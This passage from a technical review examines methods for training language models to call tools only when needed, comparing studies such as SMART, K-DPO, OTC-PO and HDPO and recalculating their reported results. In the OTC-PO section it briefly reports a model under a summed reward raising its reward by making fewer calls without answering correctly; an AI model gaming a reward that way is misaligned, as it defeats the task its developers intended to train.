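Here p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities of the next five tokens, and the weights fall from 1/3 to 1/15, so the nearest token counts most. The researchers computed the loss with no call, with a call but no result, and with both the call and its result. They kept the call if

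min(loss with no call, loss with call only) − loss with call and result ≥ threshold

One of their sentences reads "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", with a calculator call for 400 / 1400 just before the 29. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-J gives "29" a probability of 0.05 with no call, 0.10 after the call alone and 0.80 after the result, and that the other four tokens don't change. The weighted losses on "29" are 1.00, 0.77 and 0.07. The result lowers the loss by 0.77 − 0.07, or about 0.69, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but not 1. Because the filter includes the loss for the call alone, the benefit of a hint already in the request isn't counted as a benefit of the calculator.

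If GPT-J had already given "29" a probability of 0.9, no result could have lowered the loss on it by more than 0.04. The filter therefore drops calls for things the model already knows, which makes it an early test of whether a particular model needs a tool. But it measures whether a result helps predict a piece of text, not whether it helps solve a task. After the words "fast train to success" in an advertisement, a Wikipedia search returned a useless entry about a 1971 pop single but scored 0.92, so a threshold of 0.5 would keep it. The same threshold would drop a calendar call before "Easter Egg Hunt" that scored 0.33, although the researchers considered it useful.

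After training on the filtered pages, the model was somewhat selective. On T-REx, a set of statements with a missing fact, it called a tool for 40.3% of the statements. It completed 44.3% of the others correctly, compared with 34.9% of all statements when the researchers switched its tools off, so it tended to answer directly where it was stronger. When they made it start a call whenever the call marker was among its ten most likely next tokens, its call rate rose to 98.1% and its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.5%. They used this setting for their main results, which therefore came from a model that almost always called a tool. They acknowledge that their method ignores the computation a call requires.

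### Examples built from a model's mistakes

In *Making Language Models Better Tool Learners with Execution Feedback*, Qiao, Gui and colleagues (2023) trained models on questions with known answers instead of web pages. Their method, TRICE, uses direct answers as examples for questions the untrained model gets right and has ChatGPT write tool calls for the rest. It then trains the model to rank better responses above worse ones. Vicuna, a model with 7 billion weights, averaged 42.4% on eight question sets after this training, compared with 38.7% after training on tool calls alone and 33.4% on direct answers alone.

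One label per question is too crude when only part of the question needs a tool. In an illustration by Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, a person remembers that Tim Cook is associated with Apple but searches for the company's newest chip. The researchers built about 5,000 training questions with this kind of mixture, covering competition mathematics, current facts and vague requests that require asking the user for details. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o did the following:

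1. It split the question into steps and marked each one as needing a tool or not, guided by the answers in the source data. The researchers discarded questions whose steps were all of one kind.
2. It worked through the steps in order, reasoning from memory or calling a code interpreter, a search engine or a tool that asks the user.
3. It added a reason to each step for using a tool or for relying on memory.

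In the mathematics examples, 13% of the steps used a tool, compared with 20% for current facts and 45% for vague requests. People checked 5% of GPT-4o's work at each stage and approved over 95% of that sample. The researchers then fine-tuned five Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Qian and colleagues report 24% fewer tool calls and a 37% improvement in performance, both averages of relative changes. Recalculating from the individual results shows that calls fell by 65% in mathematics and 40% on current facts but rose by 33% on vague requests. The extra calls were questions to the user, and they probably helped, since each request left out two to four details. The 37% is an average of five measures, and the three that improved most concern how well the model drew out the user's preferences. Compared with each model's best baseline, accuracy rose by an average of only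 1.2 percentage points in mathematics and 8.8 points on current facts.

The researchers also tested two of the models on question sets that they hadn't used for training. GSM8K is easier than the mathematics in the training data, and MINTQA asks about new or obscure facts. The table compares each original model, when given tools and left to choose, with its trained version:

| Model | GSM8K: calls per question | GSM8K: accuracy | MINTQA: calls per question | MINTQA: accuracy |
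|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.53 → 0.76 | 83.2% → 83.4% | 4.03 → 1.06 | 16.5% → 29.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.56 → 0.45 | 55.3% → 59.0% | 6.46 → 0.99 | 10.3% → 25.8% |

The training clearly cut repeated calls without reducing accuracy. The MINTQA scores are all consistent with a sample of 97 questions, so Llama's gain there would be 13 questions. The models also averaged close to one call per question on MINTQA, and one on the current-facts test. They may simply have learned to search once per question, which works well when every question needs a search.

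GSM8K is a better test of whether a model can skip a tool altogether. Llama-3.1-8B made a needless call on 66.2% of all questions before training and 37.8% after. On the competition mathematics that resembled its training data, the rate hardly changed, going from 35.6% to 35.2%. Some of the remaining calls were trivial, such as running code to compute 30 × 40 ÷ 2 "to ensure the accuracy of my calculation". These calls are hard to remove with training examples that give a reason for every call, because a model can learn to write a plausible reason for any call.

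### Choosing how many examples should include a call

In SMART, GPT-4o decided which steps needed a tool, so all five models learned from the same labels. *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead used each model's own record. It ranked a correct answer without a tool as best, followed by a correct answer with one, a wrong answer without one, and a wrong answer with one. It then turned this ranking into examples and trained the models to imitate them, rather than using preference training.

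The researchers had the model attempt each training question repeatedly without tools. If the share of correct answers was above a cut-off, the training example was a direct answer; otherwise, it was a tool call. The cut-off depends on the price of the tool, so they trained several models with different cut-offs. In a second version, the model is trained to state its confidence along with its answer, and a program calls the tool if the confidence is too low. This version can adapt to a new price without retraining, but it needs an extra step to answer each question.

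They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three tasks. The tools were a calculator for arithmetic, a document search for TriviaQA trivia questions, and DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, for MATH. Their score is accuracy minus a penalty times the call rate, and the penalty was 0.2 for the calculator, 0.4 for search and 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the results for the first version, with call rates in brackets. The last column shows the score from always calling or never calling, whichever is higher.

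| Model and task | Accuracy: untrained | Accuracy: trained | Score: untrained → trained | Score: best fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, arithmetic | 90.3% (75%) | 96.7% (45%) | 75.3 → 87.7 | 79.0 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 89.5% (78%) | 91.1% (42%) | 58.3 → 74.2 | 62.5 |
| Llama, MATH | 73.1% (50%) | 93.1% (56%) | 43.0 → 59.8 | 51.4 |
| Qwen, arithmetic | 95.7% (83%) | 97.6% (38%) | 79.0 → 90.1 | 79.0 |
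| Qwen, TriviaQA | 90.4% (90%) | 90.7% (59%) | 54.6 → 67.1 | 54.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 77.1% (25%) | 93.9% (29%) | 62.4 → 76.5 | 74.9 |

The best evidence in this section that examples can teach selectivity is that the trained models always beat the best fixed habit, while the untrained models never did. On MATH, training raised Qwen's call rate by only four or five points but its accuracy by 17, because Qwen called on the right questions. Calling DeepSeek-R1 on a random 29% of the questions would have given about 81% accuracy instead of 93.9%. The trained models also called less often as their tool-free accuracy rose, while the untrained models' call rates barely changed.

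The gain in overall score depends on the penalty for each tool call. At a penalty of 0.6, the trained Qwen model scores only 1.6 points higher on MATH than never calling the tool, even though it answers many more questions correctly. On TriviaQA, an untrained Qwen model came within 0.1 points of the trained one when a program sampled several answers and called the tool if they disagreed. This check needs no training, but the model has to answer each question several times.

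Xu and colleagues also varied the share of examples that included a tool call. As that share rose, models became less likely to skip a tool when their own answer was wrong, but more likely to make needless calls. The total of the two errors was lowest when 40% of the arithmetic examples and 30% of the other examples included a call. A developer therefore has to choose how many examples include a call, as well as which ones.

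Fine-tuning on the model's own record didn't reduce Qwen3-4B's calls in the When2Tool experiment described earlier. In another test in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, with three models and 900 training tasks, accuracy rose by 2 to 3%, but calls didn't reliably fall either. Xu and colleagues used 10,000 examples per run, graded each question by repeated attempts and tuned the share of calls. Any of these differences could explain their better result.

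### Training on pairs

Fine-tuning only shows a model what to do. Preference training also shows it what to avoid. For each response in a pair, let h be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the frozen reference model. The DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(β × (h of the preferred response − h of the rejected one))

The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. Both h's start at zero, so the loss starts at log 2, or 0.69. It falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. So, unlike in GRPO, a pair of correct answers to 2 + 2, one with a calculator and one without, produces an update.

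Ross and colleagues used a related method, reward-aware preference optimization, to teach models what to do when a tool doesn't fit. They started with existing questions that had matching tools. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, rewrote some of the questions to leave out a detail the tool requires, so the right response was to ask for it. For others, it wrote a related question the tool couldn't answer, so the right response was to say so. Each training pair contained the right response and a wrong one, such as a call with an invented detail. So that the models would still call tools, half of the training data paired a correct call with a damaged version of it.

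The researchers compared this with plain fine-tuning on two Mistral-NeMo-Minitron models, using the Berkeley benchmark described earlier:

| Model and training | No suitable tool: made no call | Suitable tool: made the right call |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, ordinary tool examples | 41.1% | 57.9% |
| With the new examples added | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| With preference pairs | 77.4% | 54.0% |
| 8 billion weights, ordinary tool examples | 36.3% | 62.2% |
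| With the new examples added | 61.0% | 57.5% |
| With preference pairs | 78.1% | 62.5% |

Plain fine-tuning made both models too cautious, so they made fewer correct calls. With the preference pairs, the larger model avoided that loss entirely, but the smaller one avoided only about a third of it. The pairs also included damaged calls that the fine-tuning data lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The researchers kept only questions that require a tool, so every direct answer in their data counts as a fabrication. A model trained on this data can learn to decline when no tool fits, but it gets no practice at answering easy questions like 2 + 2 without a calculator.

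Zeng and colleagues built pairs for this purpose by running 1,024 attempts at each problem in the GSM8K training set and matching correct attempts that made few calls, typically none or one, with correct attempts that made many. Their method, K-DPO (knowledge-aware DPO), reduced the average number of calls by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B and 82.8% for ReTool-32B, whose earlier training had left it making about three calls on each easy problem.

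They also report that accuracy improved, but their detailed results are less uniform. The table gives accuracy with the interpreter available, and calls per problem in brackets:

| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 86.1% (2.2) | 43.3% (1.9) | 26.7% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-8B, after K-DPO | 89.6% (1.6) | 33.3% (1.4) | 33.3% (1.5) |
| ReTool-32B, before | 87.3% (2.5) | 50.0% (3.1) | 36.7% (3.1) |
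| ReTool-32B, after K-DPO | 94.2% (0.5) | 53.3% (1.2) | 43.3% (2.5) |

Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 fell ten points, from 13 correct answers out of 30 to 10. The researchers describe their scores as averages of eight attempts, but every AIME score in this table is a whole number out of 30, as if each model had tried each problem once. For a model that solves 40% of such problems, luck alone moves a single score by about nine points either way. Neither this fall nor Qwen3-8B's rise on AIME 2025, from 8 correct answers to 10, is therefore strong evidence that K-DPO changed its accuracy. Over both years, Qwen3-8B went from 21 correct answers out of 60 to 20, and ReTool-32B went from 26 to 29. K-DPO seems to have had little effect on accuracy on hard problems.

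The gains on GSM8K are more reliable because that test has 1,319 problems. But the training pairs also came from GSM8K, and most of its problems don't need a tool. In Zeng and colleagues' own survey, both models scored higher without any tools (96.1% for Qwen3-8B and 94.9% for ReTool-32B) than they did here after K-DPO, although the two experiments may not be strictly comparable. K-DPO probably raised accuracy mainly by removing harmful tool calls, and switching the interpreter off might have worked as well on this test.

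K-DPO depends on the model happening to produce a short successful attempt. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a way to construct one. A program takes a successful but wasteful attempt and removes unnecessary calls, or combines several into one, such as marking five tasks complete together. It then replays the shortened version and accepts it only if it ends in the same state without new errors. It never removes a call that changes or deletes data. The wasteful and shortened versions form a training pair. This method suits long tasks, where a program can check the final state, but it doesn't test whether the model could have recalled a fact without looking it up.

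### Choosing problems where tools help

Some models need to be taught to use tools more. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which reasons at length before answering. When the model had a code interpreter on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, it called the interpreter only 0.07 times per attempt. Its accuracy was 50.3%, compared with 54.3% without the interpreter.

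To create examples, the researchers had a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, attempt each problem several times with tools and several times without. They kept the problems on which tools raised its accuracy substantially. This comparison measures how much a tool helps, whereas most labels record only whether a model fails without one. The small model then learned from the stronger model's solutions. On problems from HMMT 2025, a student competition, it scored 75.0% with tools, compared with 69.6% after training on randomly chosen problems and 58.3% before training. On BeyondAIME, the advantage over random problems was only 1.2 points, 53.5% against 52.3%. The HMMT scores are consistent with a test of 30 problems with eight attempts at each, in which case the 5.4-point gain amounts to 13 attempts out of 240. Choosing problems this way probably helps, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

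The small model also copied the habits of the stronger model whose examples it was trained on. GPT-OSS-120B called the interpreter on 99.7% of problems, in many short steps. MiniMax-M2.7 was about as accurate but called it on 66.4% of problems and wrote longer programs. On BeyondAIME, the small model made 29.3 calls per problem after training on GPT-OSS-120B's examples and 1.2 after training on MiniMax-M2.7's. The researchers chose GPT-OSS-120B because its short programs were easier to learn from, and the small model trained on its examples was more accurate and wrote shorter responses. The call rates don't show whether either stronger model used the interpreter on the right problems.

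Training only on examples with tool calls also damaged the model's ability to work without them. Its tool-free accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It often wrote programs in its text, made up their output and continued from there, and 44% of its attempts hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Adding text-only solutions to the examples raised tool-free accuracy to 49.0% and barely changed accuracy with tools on BeyondAIME. Text-only examples therefore help preserve a model's ability to solve problems without tools, as well as teaching it when to skip them.

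*ToolVision* (2026) uses a similar mixture for questions about images. Most of its examples come from questions the model in training gets wrong, and a smaller number are short direct answers. A stronger model proposes the tool calls, and a committee of eight models, including some about as capable as the one in training, evaluates whether each result is useful. This check matters because a result that helps a strong model may not help a weak one.

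### Labels that go out of date

A label describes a particular model at a particular time. SMART's labels reflect GPT-4o's judgement, so they may not suit a model with 7 billion or 70 billion weights. In the recipe for thinking models, the choice of problems reflects where tools helped GPT-OSS-120B. Xu and colleagues avoid this mismatch by using the model's own record, but that record starts to go out of date as soon as training begins.

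*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) gives an example of how quickly this can happen. While DeepEyes, a model that answers questions about images, was being trained with a zoom tool, its accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3% on V*, a test of finding small details. If a researcher had labelled the 28.1% of questions it first missed as needing a tool, at least two in five of those labels would have been wrong by the end, when it missed only 16.7%. The paper's method instead selects training questions on which a correct zoomed image helps the current model.

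Training can also make "no tool needed" labels wrong. After the tool-only examples reduced Qwen3-4B-Thinking's tool-free accuracy by 20 points, it could no longer solve many problems that it had once solved alone, and following a "no tool needed" label on those problems would have led it to a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning after the examples can change a model's habits again. Hu and colleagues found that, after this step, their model trained on the most tool calls almost stopped making them.

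Researchers can update the labels by repeating the tool-free attempts, but doing this ten times during training for 16,000 questions would take about 120 hours on one GPU at the speed Kumar and colleagues reported. Reinforcement learning already produces new attempts from the current model at every step, so researchers can skip the labelling and lower the reward for attempts that call tools.

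## What happens when training puts a price on every call?

On a question like 2 + 2, even a tiny penalty for tool calls makes GRPO favor direct answers over equally correct ones that use a calculator. Suppose two attempts use a calculator, two answer directly and all four are correct. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, the direct answers earn 1 and the others earn 0.95. The mean is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so GRPO gives the direct answers an advantage of +1 and the calculator answers −1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a penalty of 0.0005 would produce the same advantages, and so would any other positive penalty as long as every attempt is correct.

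The penalty for calling a tool makes no difference when only attempts that use the tool succeed. On 347 × 28, the attempt that used the calculator would get a reward of 0.95 and the three wrong ones 0, so the successful attempt's advantage would still be +1.73.

The size of the price matters on questions that a model can get right either way. If a correct answer earns r after a call and 1 without one, and a wrong answer earns 0, the slope from the earlier formula becomes

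p(1 − p)(rC − D)

For the question that a model gets right 95% of the time alone and 97% of the time with a tool, an r of 0.95 makes rC 0.92. That is below 0.95, so training now favours the direct answer. If the tool raises accuracy from 20% to 60%, rC is 0.57, which is above 0.20, so training still favours the call. Penalizing each call therefore builds the decision rule into training, and the outcome depends on the size of the penalty.

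### Multiplying the reward by an efficiency score

Wang and colleagues, who proposed tool productivity as a measure, also designed a training method to raise it, optimal tool call-controlled policy optimization (OTC-PO). Its reward is

reward = α × efficiency score × correctness

Correctness is 1 or 0, and α is a constant that they set to 1. They wrote one efficiency score for GRPO and another for proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that uses a critic instead of comparing a group of attempts. In the PPO version, an attempt with m calls scores

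cos(mπ ÷ (2m + c))

where c is the largest number of calls allowed, which was 4 in the search experiments. The GRPO version also uses n, the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the question so far. If n is 0, the formula is the same cosine. Otherwise the score is

sin(fπ ÷ 2n), where f = 2nm ÷ (m + n)

| Calls in a correct attempt | PPO version | GRPO version, if the fewest calls so far is 1 |
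|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | (the fewest becomes 0) |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The PPO version lowers the reward for every call, including necessary ones. The GRPO version gives full reward to an attempt that makes n calls, the fewest known to work, so a necessary search isn't penalized. But one lucky guess without a search resets n to 0 for that question, and from then on even the first search lowers the reward.

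Wang and colleagues multiply the efficiency score by correctness because adding the two would reward giving up. Suppose a model gets a question right 10% of the time after one search and never without one. With a sum, one search would earn 0.10 + 0.87 = 0.97 on average, and a wrong answer without a search would earn 1. With a product, the search earns 0.087 and the direct answer earns 0. When the researchers tried the sum, the model raised its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly. Part of this problem returns if the reward also gives points for a well-formatted answer, because a wrong answer can then earn more by using fewer calls. The researchers consider that acceptable, since a wrong answer with fewer calls at least uses fewer resources.

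Even so, the penalty for each call is large. If a model is right 90% of the time after one search and 80% of the time without one, rC is 0.78 and D is 0.80, so the PPO version favours the direct answer and loses ten percentage points of accuracy. Wang and colleagues' proof that their reward doesn't reduce accuracy assumes an ideal model that gets every answer right.

They trained Qwen2.5 models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and compared them with Search-R1, which rewards only correct answers. The table gives accuracy, with searches per question in brackets:

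| Model and algorithm | Natural Questions: Search-R1 → OTC-PO | HotpotQA: Search-R1 → OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, PPO | 40.3% (1.74) → 35.5% (1.01) | 27.9% (1.72) → 26.0% (1.03) |
| 3 billion weights, GRPO | 40.4% (1.43) → 44.4% (1.01) | 31.2% (1.80) → 36.5% (1.39) |
| 7 billion weights, PPO | 44.9% (3.28) → 44.6% (1.04) | 38.0% (3.74) → 38.3% (1.46) |
| 7 billion weights, GRPO | 39.9% (1.70) → 44.4% (0.99) | 34.1% (2.11) → 36.6% (1.01) |

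The largest cut in calls, 68.3%, was for the bigger PPO model on Natural Questions, and that model lost almost no accuracy there. The smaller PPO model lost accuracy on both sets. It also lost 0.6 to 2.3 points on four of five other question sets and tied on the fifth. In the conference version of their abstract, Wang and colleagues say that accuracy holds up "especially for the larger models".

The GRPO models searched less and became more accurate. The researchers found that GRPO was less stable than PPO and that the penalty for each call delayed the collapse of training, so some of the accuracy gain may come from steadier training rather than better decisions about when to search.

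They also changed the prompt to tell the model that it can search if it lacks some knowledge, that every search should count, and that it can otherwise answer directly. Some of the drop in searches may come from this change. In their experiments with code, they left the prompt alone and calls still fell sharply. The baseline was ToRL, an earlier method that trains models to run code and rewards correct answers. On the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, OTC-PO cut calls per problem from about 2.2 to 1.1 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, and from 2.1 to between 0.7 and 0.8 for the 7-billion-parameter version. Across both models and both years, correct answers fell from 33 to 30 out of 120, a small loss that could be due to chance.

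Results on question sets outside the training data give some evidence of selectivity. The larger GRPO model averaged 0.43 searches per question on TriviaQA, so it answered at least 57% of those questions without searching. It averaged 1.22 on the multi-fact questions of MuSiQue. Its accuracy on TriviaQA was 59.7%, against 57.8% for Search-R1, and both scored 13.0% on MuSiQue. The larger PPO model averaged 1.07 searches on TriviaQA and 1.94 on MuSiQue, which is closer to one search per fact. These averages show that the GRPO model adjusted how often it searched to the kind of question, but not that it could identify which TriviaQA questions it would get wrong.

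### Taking 0.05 off for each call

Zeng and colleagues used a smaller penalty on the mathematics models whose calls had multiplied during reinforcement learning. A correct answer earns 1 minus 0.05 for each call, up to 16 calls, and a wrong answer earns −1, so even a correct answer with 16 calls earns 0.2. The gap between the rewards for a wrong answer and a correct one without calls is 2, so a single call removes 2.5% of the value of a correct answer, compared with 13% in the PPO version of OTC-PO. If a model is right 90% of the time after one call, this penalty favours a direct answer only if the model is right at least 88% of the time without the call. Under OTC-PO, the cut-off is 78%.

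The researchers also doubled the number of attempts per question from 16 to 32, so that each group of attempts would be more likely to include a correct answer with few calls. If a model produces such an answer 5% of the time, a group of 16 will contain at least one 56% of the time, and a group of 32 will 81% of the time. The researchers trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which all the attempts are correct or all are wrong, and larger groups are less likely to be discarded. A question that the model solves 95% of the time produces an all-correct group 44% of the time with 16 attempts but only 19% of the time with 32. Keeping more of these groups helps because the penalty on calls should matter most for easy questions.

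The table compares the models before and after this further training with the price. It gives accuracy, with calls per problem in brackets:

| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 0.05 off per call | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B, correct answers only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
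| Qwen2.5-32B, 0.05 off per call | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

Averaged over the three tests, the smaller model's calls fell from 5.1 per problem to 1.7 when training penalized each call. Zeng and colleagues report that the larger model's calls fell from 2.8 to 1.1, although its results on the individual tests average 2.6 before the penalty. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the smaller model and rose by about half a point for the larger.

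The largest drop in accuracy, 4.2 points on AIME 2024, is ten fewer correct attempts out of 240 (30 problems with eight attempts each). The smaller model got two more attempts right on AIME 2025. Both changes could be due to chance. The models penalized for each call also had more training than the models they are compared with, which could hide a small loss in accuracy.

Calls fell most on the problems where the models needed tools least. The smaller model made 86% fewer calls on GSM8K, 49% fewer on AIME 2024 and 71% fewer on AIME 2025, and the larger model shows the same pattern. The training seems to have sharpened the distinction between school arithmetic and competition problems, since a model that had simply become less likely to call tools would have shown similar cuts on every test. As with the search models, this is selectivity between tests. The researchers don't report call rates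 for easy and hard problems within each test after this training.

A further experiment makes it hard to know how much the larger groups mattered. Zeng and colleagues trained 7-billion-weight models with groups of 8, 16 and 32 attempts, and raised the randomness of the output along with the group size. The three models averaged 4.8, 5.1 and 4.7 calls per problem, close to the 5.1 of a model trained without the price. The researchers don't explain why calls fell by two-thirds in the main experiment and hardly at all in this one. The starting point may matter, since the main experiment began with a finished model that could already solve many problems.

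### Scoring accuracy and calls separately

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, argue that a single reward combining accuracy with a penalty for tool calls will fail. If the penalty is large, the model stops making calls it needs. With a small penalty, the spread of rewards comes mostly from differences between right and wrong answers, and after GRPO divides by that spread, the penalty is too weak to change the model's behaviour.

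Their alternative, hierarchical decoupled policy optimization (HDPO), gives each attempt two advantages. One is the ordinary GRPO advantage for accuracy, computed over all 16 attempts at the question. The other measures efficiency and compares only the correct attempts, provided there are at least two. Each correct attempt scores 1 ÷ (calls + 1), and HDPO turns these scores into advantages the way GRPO does. Wrong attempts get an efficiency advantage of zero. Training then adds the two signals, weighting accuracy at 1 and efficiency at 0.15.

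Suppose three correct attempts make 0, 1 and 3 calls. Their scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.583 and a standard deviation of 0.312. The efficiency advantages are

- 0 calls: (1 − 0.583) ÷ 0.312 = +1.34
- 1 call: (0.5 − 0.583) ÷ 0.312 = −0.27
- 3 calls: (0.25 − 0.583) ÷ 0.312 = −1.07

If the model needs a tool for a question, every correct attempt will include at least one call, so the correct attempt with the fewest calls gets the positive advantage. HDPO resembles the GRPO version of OTC-PO in this respect, except that it takes the fewest calls from within one group and keeps no record of them from earlier in training.

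Yan and colleagues say this creates a natural curriculum, in which the model learns first to be correct and then to be efficient. The second stage probably starts almost at once, because they kept only training questions that the model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. Even a question solved one time in eight will have at least two correct answers in 61% of groups of 16, and a question solved 30% of the time will have them in 97%.

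### Does a single mixed reward have to fail?

The argument about high call penalties is weak for HDPO's own efficiency score, 1 ÷ (calls + 1). If the mixed reward is correctness plus w times this score, a correct attempt with four calls earns 1 + w ÷ 5, and a wrong attempt with no calls earns w. They tie only if w is 1.25, which would value efficiency more highly than a correct answer. If the correct attempt makes m calls, they tie at w = (m + 1) ÷ m, which is always above 1. At HDPO's weight of 0.15, the correct four-call attempt earns 1.03 and the wrong one earns 0.15.

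To test the argument about low prices, add a wrong attempt with two calls to the three correct attempts above. The table compares HDPO with a mixed reward that uses the same weight of 0.15:

| Attempt | Accuracy advantage | Efficiency advantage | HDPO: accuracy + 0.15 × efficiency | Mixed reward: single advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0 calls | +0.58 | +1.34 | +0.78 | +0.71 |
| Correct, 1 call | +0.58 | −0.27 | +0.54 | +0.55 |
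| Correct, 3 calls | +0.58 | −1.07 | +0.42 | +0.46 |
| Wrong, 2 calls | −1.73 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

The gap between correct attempts with no calls and those with three calls is 0.36 under HDPO and 0.25 under the mixed reward. The mixed reward weakens the penalty on calls but doesn't remove it, and raising the weight to about 0.22 would make the two gaps equal.

When all the attempts are correct, the mixed reward makes the penalty for tool calls stronger. As with the four attempts at 2 + 2, the three correct attempts on their own would have advantages of +1.34, −0.27 and −1.07 for any positive weight, while HDPO would give them +0.20, −0.04 and −0.16. The gap in advantage between no calls and three calls therefore jumps from 0.25 to 2.41 under the mixed reward once no wrong attempts remain, but stays at 0.36 under HDPO. This is a good reason to separate the two signals, but it is nearly the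 opposite of the claim that a small penalty has no effect.

A mixed reward fails most clearly when every attempt is wrong. If three wrong attempts make 0, 1 and 3 calls, the sum again gives them advantages of +1.34, −0.27 and −1.07, so training reinforces the wrong answer that made no calls. This happens at any weight, including on the hardest questions, where the model is most likely to need help. HDPO avoids the problem by comparing calls only among correct attempts. OTC-PO also avoids it, because multiplying by zero gives every wrong attempt the same reward, and Zeng and colleagues' reward doesn't penalize wrong attempts for making calls. All three methods reward efficiency only when the answer is right, which doesn't require two separate advantages.

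### The results for Metis

Yan and colleagues used HDPO to train Metis, a model that answers questions about images and can run Python code, search the web for text and search for images. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned it on examples and then trained it on about 5,000 questions. They also trained versions with other efficiency weights. With a weight of zero, HDPO is the same as ordinary GRPO.

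| Training | V* | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | CharXiv reasoning | MathVista | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 86.4% | 78.9% | 74.6% | 46.3% | 76.3% | 72.5% |
| Weight 0 (GRPO) | 88.7% | 81.0% | 79.2% | 51.0% | 76.9% | 75.4% |
| Weight 0.10 | 88.0% | 83.5% | 81.0% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 76.5% |
| Weight 0.15 (Metis) | 91.1% | 83.5% | 82.0% | 54.1% | 78.0% | 77.7% |
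| Weight 0.20 | 87.4% | 82.5% | 80.5% | 51.5% | 77.2% | 75.8% |

The HRBench tests use high-resolution images, and CharXiv consists of questions about charts from scientific papers. Metis beat the GRPO version by 1.1 to 3.1 points on all five tests. Yan and colleagues attribute this to fewer distracting calls. They read the lower scores at 0.20 as a sign that too strong a penalty discourages calls the model needs.

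The results don't fully support that reading. Each weight has a single score per test, and on V* the scores go down, up and down again as the weight rises, which looks more like variation between training runs than a smooth peak. The weight of 0.15 also appears to have been chosen by its scores on the same tests used to report Metis's performance, which favours that weight. Still, all three positive weights beat GRPO on the other four tests, so penalizing tool calls probably didn't harm accuracy there.

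Metis's biggest improvement over Qwen3-VL-8B was on WeMath, where accuracy rose from 38.8% to 65.2%. The sweep of weights doesn't include WeMath, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the penalty on tool calls, the examples or reinforcement learning in general.

### From 98% to 2%

Yan and colleagues say that Metis reduces tool use from 98% to 2% while becoming more accurate. Those results don't show whether the model still calls a tool on the questions it can't answer alone.

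If one question in ten is hard for a model, a call rate of 2% lets it use a tool on at most a fifth of the hard ones. Metis gets 45.9% of CharXiv's reasoning questions wrong. If its call rate there was 2%, it answered at least 43.9% of the questions incorrectly without calling a tool. A tool would probably have helped with some of these, though not all.

Metis can still call tools. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, it recognizes a photograph of the tomb of Cyrus the Great in Iran, searches the web for the width of the tomb's inner chamber, and answers 5.35 metres. In another, it enlarges part of a chart to compare two curves. Both calls are sensible, but a few chosen examples don't show how often Metis makes such calls.

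The penalty for tool calls may not be the main reason for the low rate of tool use. The prompt tells Metis to minimize unnecessary tool use and to answer directly whenever it is confident. The fine-tuning examples also leave out questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly in all eight attempts without tools, and include extra examples of reasoning without tools. The sweep of weights reports accuracy but not the number of calls, so it can't separate these effects from the effect of the penalty.

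Other models in the same family use tools fairly rarely without a penalty for each call. Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-Thinking models on examples, about a quarter of which included a tool call. During ordinary GRPO, the models used tools in only 20% to 35% of attempts. The researchers considered this too low, so when all of a question's tool-using attempts failed, their method kept the reasoning before the call and had the model try different calls from that point. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on nine tests by 1.8 points over GRPO, with most of the improvement on tests that rely heavily on tools.

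Whether a low call rate hurts accuracy therefore depends on the test. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran two earlier models that write code to work with images, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, first with their tools and then with a prompt that forbade them. On V*, which Yan and colleagues also use, Thyme scored 82.7% with tools and 83.8% without, and DeepEyesV2 scored 82.2% and 80.6%. A third model, trained without any tool calls, scored 83.2%. Of the problems solved with tools, 96.0% for Thyme and 93.2% for DeepEyesV2 were also solved in at least one of the two settings without tools. These percentages somewhat overstate the overlap, since a problem had two chances to count, but they suggest that a model could stop using tools on these tests and lose little accuracy.

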